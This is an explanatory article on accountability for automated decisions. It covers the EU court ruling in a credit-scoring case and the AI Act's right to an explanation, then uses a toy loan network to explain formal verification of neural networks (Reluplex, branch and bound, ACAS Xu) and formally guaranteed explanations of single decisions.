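# Three ways to explain AI decisions: proving that a system obeys rules, showing the features it has learned, and having it explain itself

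## What must be known about an AI decision to hold someone to account for it?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how people can find out why a computer system produced a particular output. It matters most when the output decides something about a person. Banks, employers and hospitals now rely on systems that nobody programmed rule by rule. Instead, an engineer supplies past examples, a learning algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit those examples, and the finished system scores new people. Researchers have tried to make such systems accountable in three ways: proving mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule, showing what it has learned to detect, and having it give its own reasons. Which of these helps depends on what the person asking needs to know, and European law has recently become more specific about that.

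### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month with a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the specialist company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the assessment, she could not afford the contract. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February in case C-203/22, describes what followed.

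CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrecy. It had already sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced. The company gave her no further information, the city council of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK took the council to court. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information she had been given, including the score, indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she could not be relied on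 to pay 10 euros a month.

That court appointed an expert, who listed what the company would have to hand over: the personal data it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this. A trained person could use that material to recompute her score and check whether it matched.

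The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", and that CK may demand a concise and intelligible account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step meets that standard, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The company need not disclose its full algorithm, but it cannot use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The judges suggested that, for profiling of this sort, it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press office summed up the duty as letting people understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. The explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest a fully automated decision, which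 they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it.

The judges struck down an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must now show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. CK may therefore have to trust a judge who has read material she hasn't seen. Cryptographers have another way to handle this conflict, zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

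The important word in the judgment is probably "actually". An explanation that reads well but describes some other calculation would not satisfy the judgment, and the judges said that the company must explain why the result it gave CK differed from the result of the real profiling. They said less about how anyone could check that an explanation describes the real calculation. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. Under the judges' answer, she can check that her personal data are correct and see the credit profile, but the answer contains no comparable test for the explanation. The Vienna court then had to apply the judgment to the dispute.

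### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, also gives people a right to an explanation. The current text of *Article 86*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes.

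Article 86 goes further in one respect than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which cover only decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, EU judges had already interpreted that phrase broadly enough to include a score on which a lender draws strongly. Article 86 has no such condition, so a bank would still owe the applicant an explanation if a loan officer considered the score before deciding. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

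In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It moved the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. It did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

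Article 113 of the Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets a general application date of 2 August 2026 and then lists exceptions. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which none of the exceptions mentions, so going by the wording, it has applied since 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the same date in a consumer manual before the amendment.

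It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the list already exists and identifies the systems well enough. Still, it seems at least as natural to read Article 86 as a right that is in force but has little to apply to for another year.

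The other difficulty could last longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes the organisations that use a system as well as those that make it. On a literal reading, a bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The exemption can also be read more narrowly, so that Article 86 would still apply. The recital on it is about giving providers time, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes it as relief from the high-risk obligations, which are mostly in Chapter III. For now, somebody in CK's position would do better to rely on the GDPR.

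### Why the makers of a neural network may have no explanation to give

In CK's case the obstacle was secrecy. The expert's list refers to a formula, factors and intervals, which suggests that someone at the company could have explained the score. With a neural network, even the company may be unable to explain a score.

A neural network is a calculation made up of many small, similar steps, called units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations from one layer of units are the inputs to the next, until the last layer produces the output, such as a credit score or the probability that a scan shows a tumour.

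A network's weights usually start as random numbers and are then set by training, not chosen by a person. A training program runs the network on an example for which it has the right answer (such as a past borrower who did or did not repay), measures the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for all the examples, often many times. The network comes to respond to properties of the input that help it get the answers right. A feature is a property that the network has learned to detect and that it represents in its activations. In a network that sorts photographs, a feature might be a curved edge or a dog's ear.

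A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or word fragment at a time. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because the output is text, users can ask for reasons and will get some.

The designers can print out every weight in any of these networks, but they cannot read the printout as a list of reasons. The weights have no labels, and what each one contributes to a decision depends on the activation it multiplies. That activation depends on the input and on all the weights in earlier layers, so a weight that matters a great deal for one applicant may do nothing for the next. Networks also tend to spread a single feature over many units, and to use a single unit for several unrelated features. Training ordinarily rewards right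 answers whether or not a person could follow the calculation, so it does nothing to discourage this. The problem already exists in networks with a few thousand weights, and it is worse in the largest language models, which have hundreds of billions or more.

### A lender with a network of two units

It helps to have a network small enough to work through with a pencil. Suppose a lender considers only an applicant's income i and debt d, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network has two units:

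h1 = max(0, i − d)

h2 = max(0, i − d − 0.5)

Here max(0, x) means x, or 0 if x is negative. The lender approves the loan if the score, h1 − h2, is at least 0.3. The weights are all 1 or −1, so they aren't written out in the formulas. Each unit multiplies income by 1 and debt by −1, and the score multiplies h1 by 1 and h2 by −1. The only constant is the −0.5 in h2. Two people apply.

| Applicant | Income i | Debt d | i − d | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
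|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | approved |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |

The network has only six weights and a constant, so what it does can be described in words. The activation h1 measures how much income exceeds debt, and the score depends only on this surplus. The unit h2 stays at zero until the surplus passes 0.5, then grows as fast as h1. Because h2 is subtracted in the score, the score never rises above 0.5. Applicant A would score 0.5 with a surplus of either 0.6 or 1.

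Even in a network this small, someone who reads the weights one unit at a time can be misled. On its own, h2 looks like a penalty for being well off, because it rises with income and lowers the score. When h2 is read together with h1, it turns out to cap the score at a level above the pass mark, so it never causes anyone to be refused a loan.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose B asks why the lender refused. A clerk might answer that B's credit history is too short. Many people would accept that, but it is false, because the network has no input for credit history. Or the clerk might say that B's debts are too high, which is harder to fault because debt does lower the surplus. But if B paid off all the debt, the surplus and the score would both be 0.2, and the lender would refuse again. B needs to hear that income must exceed debt by at least 0.3, and that no reduction in debt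 will be enough at this level of income. With the debt unchanged, B's income would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, using terms from earlier research. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the system arrived at its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The remark about credit history is plausible but unfaithful. A printout of the weights would be faithful but useless to B. The paper also argues that faithfulness comes in degrees. This fits the remark about debt, which names something that did enter the calculation but still gives B the wrong idea of what to do.

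Researchers often evaluate explanations by showing them to people and asking how good they are. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that these people do not know what the system did, so their ratings can measure only plausibility. Tests of faithfulness have to work on the system itself, for instance by changing the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Their example of the danger was a judge who is given a convincing but wrong explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and who would be better off without the explanation.

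The European judgment requires an explanation to be faithful to what the company "actually applied" and intelligible, meaning that CK can follow it, whatever she thinks of it. The phrase "equal weighting" is inadequate for her even on a generous reading. The loan network also gives income and debt weights of equal size, and its owner could truthfully tell B this, but B would learn nothing from it about the pass mark or how far away it was.

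### Three questions to put to a system

Unlike B, a regulator who supervises the lender wants to know whether the system always obeys a given rule, for example that nobody whose debt exceeds their income gets a loan, even for people who have not applied yet. Testing a million applicants would not show how the system will treat the next one. Researchers in formal verification therefore write the rule as a mathematical specification and run a program called a verifier, which tries to prove that the network meets the specification for every input in a stated range. If the network does not always meet it, the verifier may instead find a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the rule. Either result is useful, but someone has to think of the rule first.

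That is a serious limitation when nobody knows what the network has learned. Other researchers examine a network's activations to find out what it has learned to detect. The loan network detects the surplus of income over debt. A network trained on real loan files might detect a pattern of addresses that acts as a proxy for ethnicity, which an auditor told only about income and debt would not have thought to forbid.

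The remaining question is what reasons the system gives for its decision. The loan network can't give any, because it outputs only a number. A language model handling the same application could write B a courteous, detailed letter within seconds. B would then be in roughly the position CK was in when the company wrote to her, with an explanation but no way to tell whether it described the calculation that led to the refusal.

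## How can a neural network be proved to obey a rule?

Suppose a regulator requires the lender to approve everyone with an income of at least 0.7 and a debt of at most 0.3. Income and debt can take any value in those ranges, so the rule covers infinitely many possible applicants. Before a verifier can prove that the network obeys the rule for all of them, someone has to write the rule as a specification.

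### Turning a rule into a specification

A specification has a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which says what the output must be for every input in that set. Here the precondition is that i lies between 0.7 and 1 and d between 0 and 0.3, and the postcondition is that the score is at least 0.3. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard file format that defines what would count as a counterexample. A verifier proves the rule by showing that none exists. Equivalently, it can find the lowest score that any input in the set can get and check that this is at least 0.3.

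Verifiers most often check robustness, the rule that small changes to an input never change the decision. The precondition covers one input and everything within a small distance of it. For example, Applicant A has an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.1. If both figures were wrong by as much as 0.25, the applicant would still get the loan, because income would still exceed debt by at least 0.3.

A monotonicity rule sets the direction in which an input may move the output, for example that more income never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict loan defaults from records of past loans. They required that the predicted risk never fall as bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio went up, and never rise with credit score, length of employment or annual income. Spot checks are a poor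 test of monotonicity because they can miss violations. On a dataset of criminal records, Liu and colleagues found a network that looked monotone when they varied one of a defendant's attributes at a time, but broke the rule when several changed together.

The loan network is monotone in income, despite the apparent penalty in h2. The rate at which the score changes as income rises depends on which units are on, meaning that their activation is above zero. If both units are off, the rate is 0. If only h1 is on, it is 1, and if both are on, it is 1 − 1 = 0. If only h2 were on, the rate would be −1 and the rule would fail, but this never happens because h2 comes on only when the surplus passes 0.5, and h1 is already on by then. Liu and colleagues automated this kind of check by giving each unit a variable that is 1 for on and 0 for off and using a solver to find the lowest possible rate. In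 one network that they proved monotone, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so the signs of the weights alone could not have established the rule.

Individual fairness requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as sex or race, never changes the result. Because this rule compares two people, *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses two copies of the network and searches for a pair of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but get different decisions. It can also check a stricter version, in which the two people may differ slightly in other ways, such as by five years in age, and a narrower version that covers only a chosen group of applicants.

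*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates a partial result with a small hiring network. The network's inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex, and 0 to 5 years of experience, so there are 30 possible pairs of a woman and an otherwise identical man. The network accepts a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience but rejects the matching man, so the rule fails. The method still proves that the rule holds for everyone with an interview score of 4 or 5, which covers 12 pairs, and then for everyone with a score of 3, which covers another 6.

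The loan network trivially satisfies individual fairness because none of its inputs is a protected attribute. A network that used addresses as a proxy for ethnicity could satisfy it for the same reason.

### The lender's rule, worked by hand

The quickest way to bound the score is to carry the range of possible values through the network one step at a time. For the applicants under the regulator's rule, the surplus i − d lies between 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and 1 − 0 = 1, so h1 does too. The total inside h2 is 0.5 less than the surplus, between −0.1 and 0.5, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.5. The score is h1 − h2, so it can't be lower than 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 or higher than 1 − 0 = 1.

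These interval bounds are correct, but they don't prove that the network obeys the rule, because the pass mark of 0.3 lies between them. The bounds are too wide because the calculation combined the lowest value of h1, which belongs to an applicant with a surplus of 0.4, with the highest value of h2, which belongs to a different applicant with a surplus of 1.

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Write s for the surplus. As s goes from 0.4 to 1, h2 stays at zero until 0.5 and then climbs to 0.5. A straight line drawn from the first point of that graph to the last never passes below it, so

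h2 ≤ (5/6)(s − 0.4)

Over this range h1 is simply s. Putting both into the score gives

score = h1 − h2 ≥ s − (5/6)(s − 0.4) = s/6 + 1/3

The right-hand side is smallest when s is smallest, and at s = 0.4 it equals 0.4. Every applicant the rule covers therefore scores at least 0.4, which clears the pass mark, so the rule holds.

A proof by cases also works. If h2 is zero, the score is s, which is at least 0.4. If h2 is above zero, it equals s − 0.5, so the score is s − (s − 0.5) = 0.5. The score is above 0.3 in both cases. This second proof needs more cases than the first but no approximation.

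The regulator might ask for a stricter rule, that everyone with an income of at least 0.6 and a debt of at most 0.4 gets the loan. The surplus can now be as low as 0.2. The upper line runs from s = 0.2 to s = 1, and the same steps give a lower bound of 0.2 on the score. This is below 0.3, but that doesn't refute the rule, since the interval bounds were also too low for a rule that was true. Running the network on the corner where the bound is lowest settles the matter. An applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.4 has h1 = 0.2 and h2 = 0, scores 0.2, and is refused, which is a counterexample to the rule.

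Finding a counterexample does not repair the network, as *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out about fairness. One remedy is to use the verifier during training. Liu and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for breaking monotonicity, then ran the verifier. Each time the network failed, they multiplied the penalty by ten and retrained. On the loan data, the network that passed was right 65.2 percent of the time, about the same as the best earlier methods for building monotone models.

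### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. Interval bounds and straight-line bounds are sound because the range they compute always contains every score the network can produce. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Interval bounds are not complete, as the regulator's first rule showed. Splitting is complete if the program continues until every unit is fixed as on or off in each case, because the whole network is then linear within each case and the program can find the lowest score exactly.

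For a regulator, a verifier's soundness matters more when it reports that a rule is proved than when it reports that the rule is broken. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple way to catch a wrong proof. In the competition that Kaulen and colleagues report, when two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply a valid counterexample.

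### Why the number of cases explodes

The loan network's two units have four combinations of on and off, one of which never happens. Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations, so a network with n units has up to 2^n cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A cleverer algorithm can usually avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems. A program can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer to any of them if it has the right hint, and a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving them all. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

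Their argument turns a well-known puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The calculation 1 − x turns true into false and back. For three entries a, b and c, the calculation

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

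gives 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. A network can do this for every clause and add up the results. With ten clauses, the total reaches 10 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input brings the output to 10 would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The inputs of a network can be any number between 0 and 1, however, so the construction also needs a way to rule out values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the original device for this did not work, since an input of one half got past it. They replaced it with

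max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The conclusion survived, and the repair made clearer where the difficulty comes from. Once somebody says which units are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and computers solve those quickly even in large numbers. The hard part is guessing the pattern. If the number of units with a max in them stays below a fixed limit, the problem is no longer hard in this sense, but without a limit Sälzer and Lange found it hard even for networks with a single layer.

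NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The networks that people actually want to check may be kinder, and verifiers depend on this.

### Reluplex

General-purpose solvers treat each unit as an either-or choice and can end up working through the combinations. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to delay those choices as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with trial values for all the variables and repeatedly corrects any outside their allowed range. It cannot handle max(0, x) directly, so Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the total going in and one for the activation coming out, and temporarily allows the activation to differ from max(0, total).

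Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a two-unit network whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1. The task is to find an input in that range for which the output is at least 0.5. Every value starts at zero. Reluplex first raises the output to 0.5, which requires the first unit's activation to be 0.5 as well. But that unit's incoming total is still zero, which would give an activation of zero, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5. This makes the network's input 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly gives zero. All the conditions now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on either unit.

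If the program has to correct the same unit five times, it splits, first assuming that the unit is on and then, if necessary, that it is off. Each assumption narrows the ranges of other variables, which often settles more units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. When an assumption leads to a contradiction, the program identifies the earlier assumption that caused it and returns directly to that one.

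Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five other programs on eight simple problems about two aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Of the four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two problems each and two solved none. Katz and colleagues proved the Reluplex method sound and complete, but acknowledged that their program lacked a strict guarantee of soundness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed.

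### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now start, as the hand proof did, by computing bounds on each unit's incoming total. In the hand proof, h1 was on for every applicant under the rule, so its formula was exact. Researchers call a unit unstable if its total can fall on either side of zero, as h2's could, and only unstable units need an approximation. The verifier encloses the graph of an unstable unit between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, as before. The lower line passes through zero, with a slope that the verifier can choose anywhere from 0 to 1.

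Starting at the output, the program replaces each unit with whichever line gives a safe bound, writes the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. This produces one linear formula that the true output never falls below. For the loan network, the formula was (i − d)/6 + 1/3. Income raises the formula's value and debt lowers it, so the program can easily find the lowest value over a box of inputs by using the lowest income and the highest debt.

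With many layers the approximations pile up and the bound may be too low to prove anything. Branch and bound restores completeness. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole set of inputs. If it clears the mark, the rule holds.
2. If it doesn't, look for a counterexample. If one turns up, the rule fails.
3. Otherwise split the problem, either by cutting the set of inputs in two or by treating one unstable unit as on in one part and off in the other.
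4. Repeat on each part until every part clears the mark or one of them yields a counterexample.

Splitting a unit makes it linear in each part, so it needs no approximation there. Each part also adds a condition, such as "the surplus is above 0.5", which plain bound propagation cannot use. Without combining these conditions, a verifier can mistake an impossible case for a violation. In the monotonicity check, for example, the case with h2 on and h1 off looks like a violation, but no applicant meets both conditions. Earlier verifiers used a linear-programming solver to rule out such impossible cases, which was slow.

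*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead multiplies each condition by an adjustable number, beta, and adds the result to the bound. Every beta of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the program can stop adjusting beta at any time without risking a false proof. If a case is impossible, the program can raise the bound without limit and so discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete.

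The Beta-CROWN paper compared its verifier with an older branch-and-bound verifier on 100 robustness questions about a small image classifier. The older verifier processed about 1,000 subproblems per question, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36 percent of the questions. Beta-CROWN processed about 208,000 subproblems per question, took 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3 percent. It was faster despite the extra splitting because a graphics processor could compute each bound very quickly.

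Splitting also makes a large difference. For one network that reads handwritten digits, straight-line bounds alone proved robustness for 15.8 percent of 1,000 images, while branch and bound proved it for 72.7 percent. No verifier could have exceeded 73.2 percent, because attacks had found counterexamples for many of the rest.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, combines these techniques. The "alpha" refers to the adjustable slope of the lower line. An addition, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), removes input regions that the program has already proved safe, so that later splits do not cover them again. The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, and much current research is about which unit to split next.

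These verification methods are less suited to fairness rules than to robustness rules. Kim and colleagues gave alpha-beta-CROWN a merged network made of two copies of the original, one for each group. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at proving fairness.

### Ten rules for avoiding a collision

The best-known test of these methods used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks of 300 units each, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two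 speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (carry on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers had run an earlier system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted to cover the situations in between as well, so they wrote ten specifications for the networks and used Reluplex to check whether the networks met them.

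| | Rule in words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3 | If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 |
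| 4 | The same if it is straight ahead and moving away, but more slowly | proved for 42 |
| 5 | If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 |
| 6 | If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | out of time on 1 |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | refuted for 1 |
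| 9 | If another aircraft is near, the advice is "strong left" even if it was "weak right" before | proved for 1 |
| 10 | If it is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (a different network from rule 6) | proved for 1 |

The rules are less precise in words than in mathematics. In rule 3, "straight ahead" means within 0.06 radians (about three and a half degrees) of the aircraft's heading and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, so the proof doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away. The rule also applies only when both aircraft are above a stated speed.

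The 41 proofs of rule 1 took about 110 hours in total, and rule 6 took 50 hours for a single network. Even so, the deepest chain of nested splits was far shorter than 300, so the program never came close to the worst case.

The counterexample to rule 8 exposed a real fault. The network departed from the original table on that input, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For rule 2, the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the rule needed correcting. The networks lean strongly towards repeating their previous advice, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to go on turning even when the other aircraft is far away. The single counterexample for each network did not show how common this behaviour was. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that, for one of the networks, at least 2.35 percent of the inputs covered by rule 2 break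 it.

Later verifiers filled some of the gaps. ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists a limit of 116 seconds for each question. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports that a verifier called nnenum checked rules 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Rule 1 held on every network, including the four on which Reluplex had run out of time. Rules 3 and 4 each failed on three networks. These must be the three that Katz and colleagues had left out of their specifications, since they had proved both rules for the other 42. All three are for aircraft that have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation and were last told "clear of conflict", so it may be reasonable for these networks to give that advice again.

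## Can a proof explain a single decision?

A proof that everyone with a certain profile gets a loan doesn't explain why the lender refused applicant B. B has an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.5, and wants to know which of these figures mattered. To find out, researchers in formal explainability give the verifier a specification about B alone. They fix some of B's figures, let the others take any value from 0 to 1, and use the verifier to check whether the decision can change.

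### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any input from the set would lose the guarantee. For B, income alone is a sufficient reason, since the lender would refuse even if B had no debt. Debt alone is not sufficient, because someone with a debt of 0.5 and an income of 0.9 would get the loan.

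A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change can reverse the decision. B's only contrastive explanation is also income, since raising it to 0.8 leads to approval. This is close to the kind of explanation the EU judges suggested for CK.

The smallest set of changes is not always the easiest to make. B could also get the loan by raising income to just 0.3 and paying off the debt. This pair of changes doesn't count as a contrastive explanation, because changing income alone is enough, but B would probably prefer to hear about this option.

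The two kinds of explanation can include different inputs. Applicant C, in the last row below, has the same income as B but more debt.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | approved | income and debt together | income; debt |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | refused | income | income |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | refused | income; debt | income and debt together |

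Either of C's figures alone guarantees refusal, so C has to change both to be approved. A needs both figures for approval, so a bad enough change in either would lose A the loan.

This pattern holds for every classifier. Each sufficient reason shares at least one input with each contrastive explanation. If some pair had no input in common, changing the contrastive inputs could reverse the decision while the sufficient reason stayed fixed, but a sufficient reason guarantees the decision. The sufficient reasons are exactly the sets of inputs that overlap every contrastive explanation and would no longer do so if any input were removed. The same is true with the two kinds of explanation swapped. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. Because of it, a complete list of one kind is enough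 to work out the other without running the network again.

### Freeing one input at a time

With n inputs there are 2^n sets that might be a sufficient reason, but a program does not have to test them all. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used a deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every input at the applicant's value.
2. Free one input and ask the verifier whether the decision can now change.
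3. If it can't, leave that input free. If it can, fix the input again and keep it.
4. Repeat for each remaining input.

For B, suppose the program frees debt first. The verifier proves that the lender always refuses at an income of 0.2, so debt stays free. The program then frees income too, and the verifier finds a counterexample, such as an income of 0.9 with a debt of 0.1. The program therefore fixes income at 0.2 again and, after two calls to the verifier, returns income alone as the explanation.

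In general, the program calls the verifier once per input. One pass is enough because freeing more inputs never rules out a counterexample, so an input that the program had to keep early on would still be needed later. If the verifier stops without an answer, the program keeps the input. The resulting explanation still guarantees the decision, but may be longer than necessary.

When a decision has several sufficient reasons, the order in which inputs are freed determines which reason is found. For C, freeing debt first leaves income as the reason, and freeing income first leaves debt. With more inputs, some orders may also give longer reasons than others. Ignatiev and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds a reason with the fewest possible inputs. It proposes a small set of inputs, and if the verifier finds a counterexample, the next proposal must include at least one of the inputs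 that the counterexample changed. The number of verifier calls can grow exponentially.

### From voting records to photographs

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the deletion algorithm on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On 12 small datasets, each with 9 to 32 inputs, an optimisation solver took less than a second per explanation on average. One dataset held the votes of members of the US House of Representatives on 16 issues, which the networks used to predict each member's party. The researchers trained four networks separately on this dataset and examined why one member was classified as a Republican. Depending on the network, three to five of the member's votes were enough to guarantee that classification, whatever the other votes were.

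Images were harder to explain. On networks that told two handwritten digits apart, an explanation took about 53 seconds and kept 64 percent of the 784 pixels on average. The program worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it tended to free the top of the image and keep the bottom. The researchers acknowledged that such an explanation was logically correct but might not give a user a reasonable hint about why the network classified the image as that digit.

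*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) made two changes. It let each freed pixel vary only within a set distance of its original value, and it freed pixels in order, starting with those that affected the network's confidence least. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten units, and a limit of 5 percent of the brightness range, the average explanation had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds. Freeing pixels in a random order gave 294 pixels. For a network that reads traffic signs, with a limit of 0.5 percent, the averages were 357 pixels and 14 minutes.

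Some of the retained pixels were in the empty background. Recognising a 2 also depends on certain pixels being dark, since lighting them up might turn the image into a 0 or a 3. Someone looking at the picture probably wouldn't mention those pixels.

The algorithm also produces a counterfactual for each pixel it keeps, with no extra computation, because the verifier's counterexample is an altered image that gets a different answer. That image may differ from the original in all the freed pixels as well as the retained one, so the change may be large.

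The guarantee is the reason to accept these running times. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that looks for parts of an image that are almost sufficient for the decision. Anchors took 26 seconds per traffic sign. But when they overlaid other images on the parts Anchors had left out, 1,000 times per sign, the decision stayed the same every time for only 15 of 100 explanations.

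VeriX also handled a traffic-sign network of about 106,000 units by using a faster verifier that is sound but incomplete. Each explanation took nearly two and a half hours and could include more pixels than necessary. Later work has tried to make fewer calls to the verifier or speed up each call. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, which tests batches of pixels and splits a batch only when the test fails. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts from a simplified version of the network and refines it as needed.

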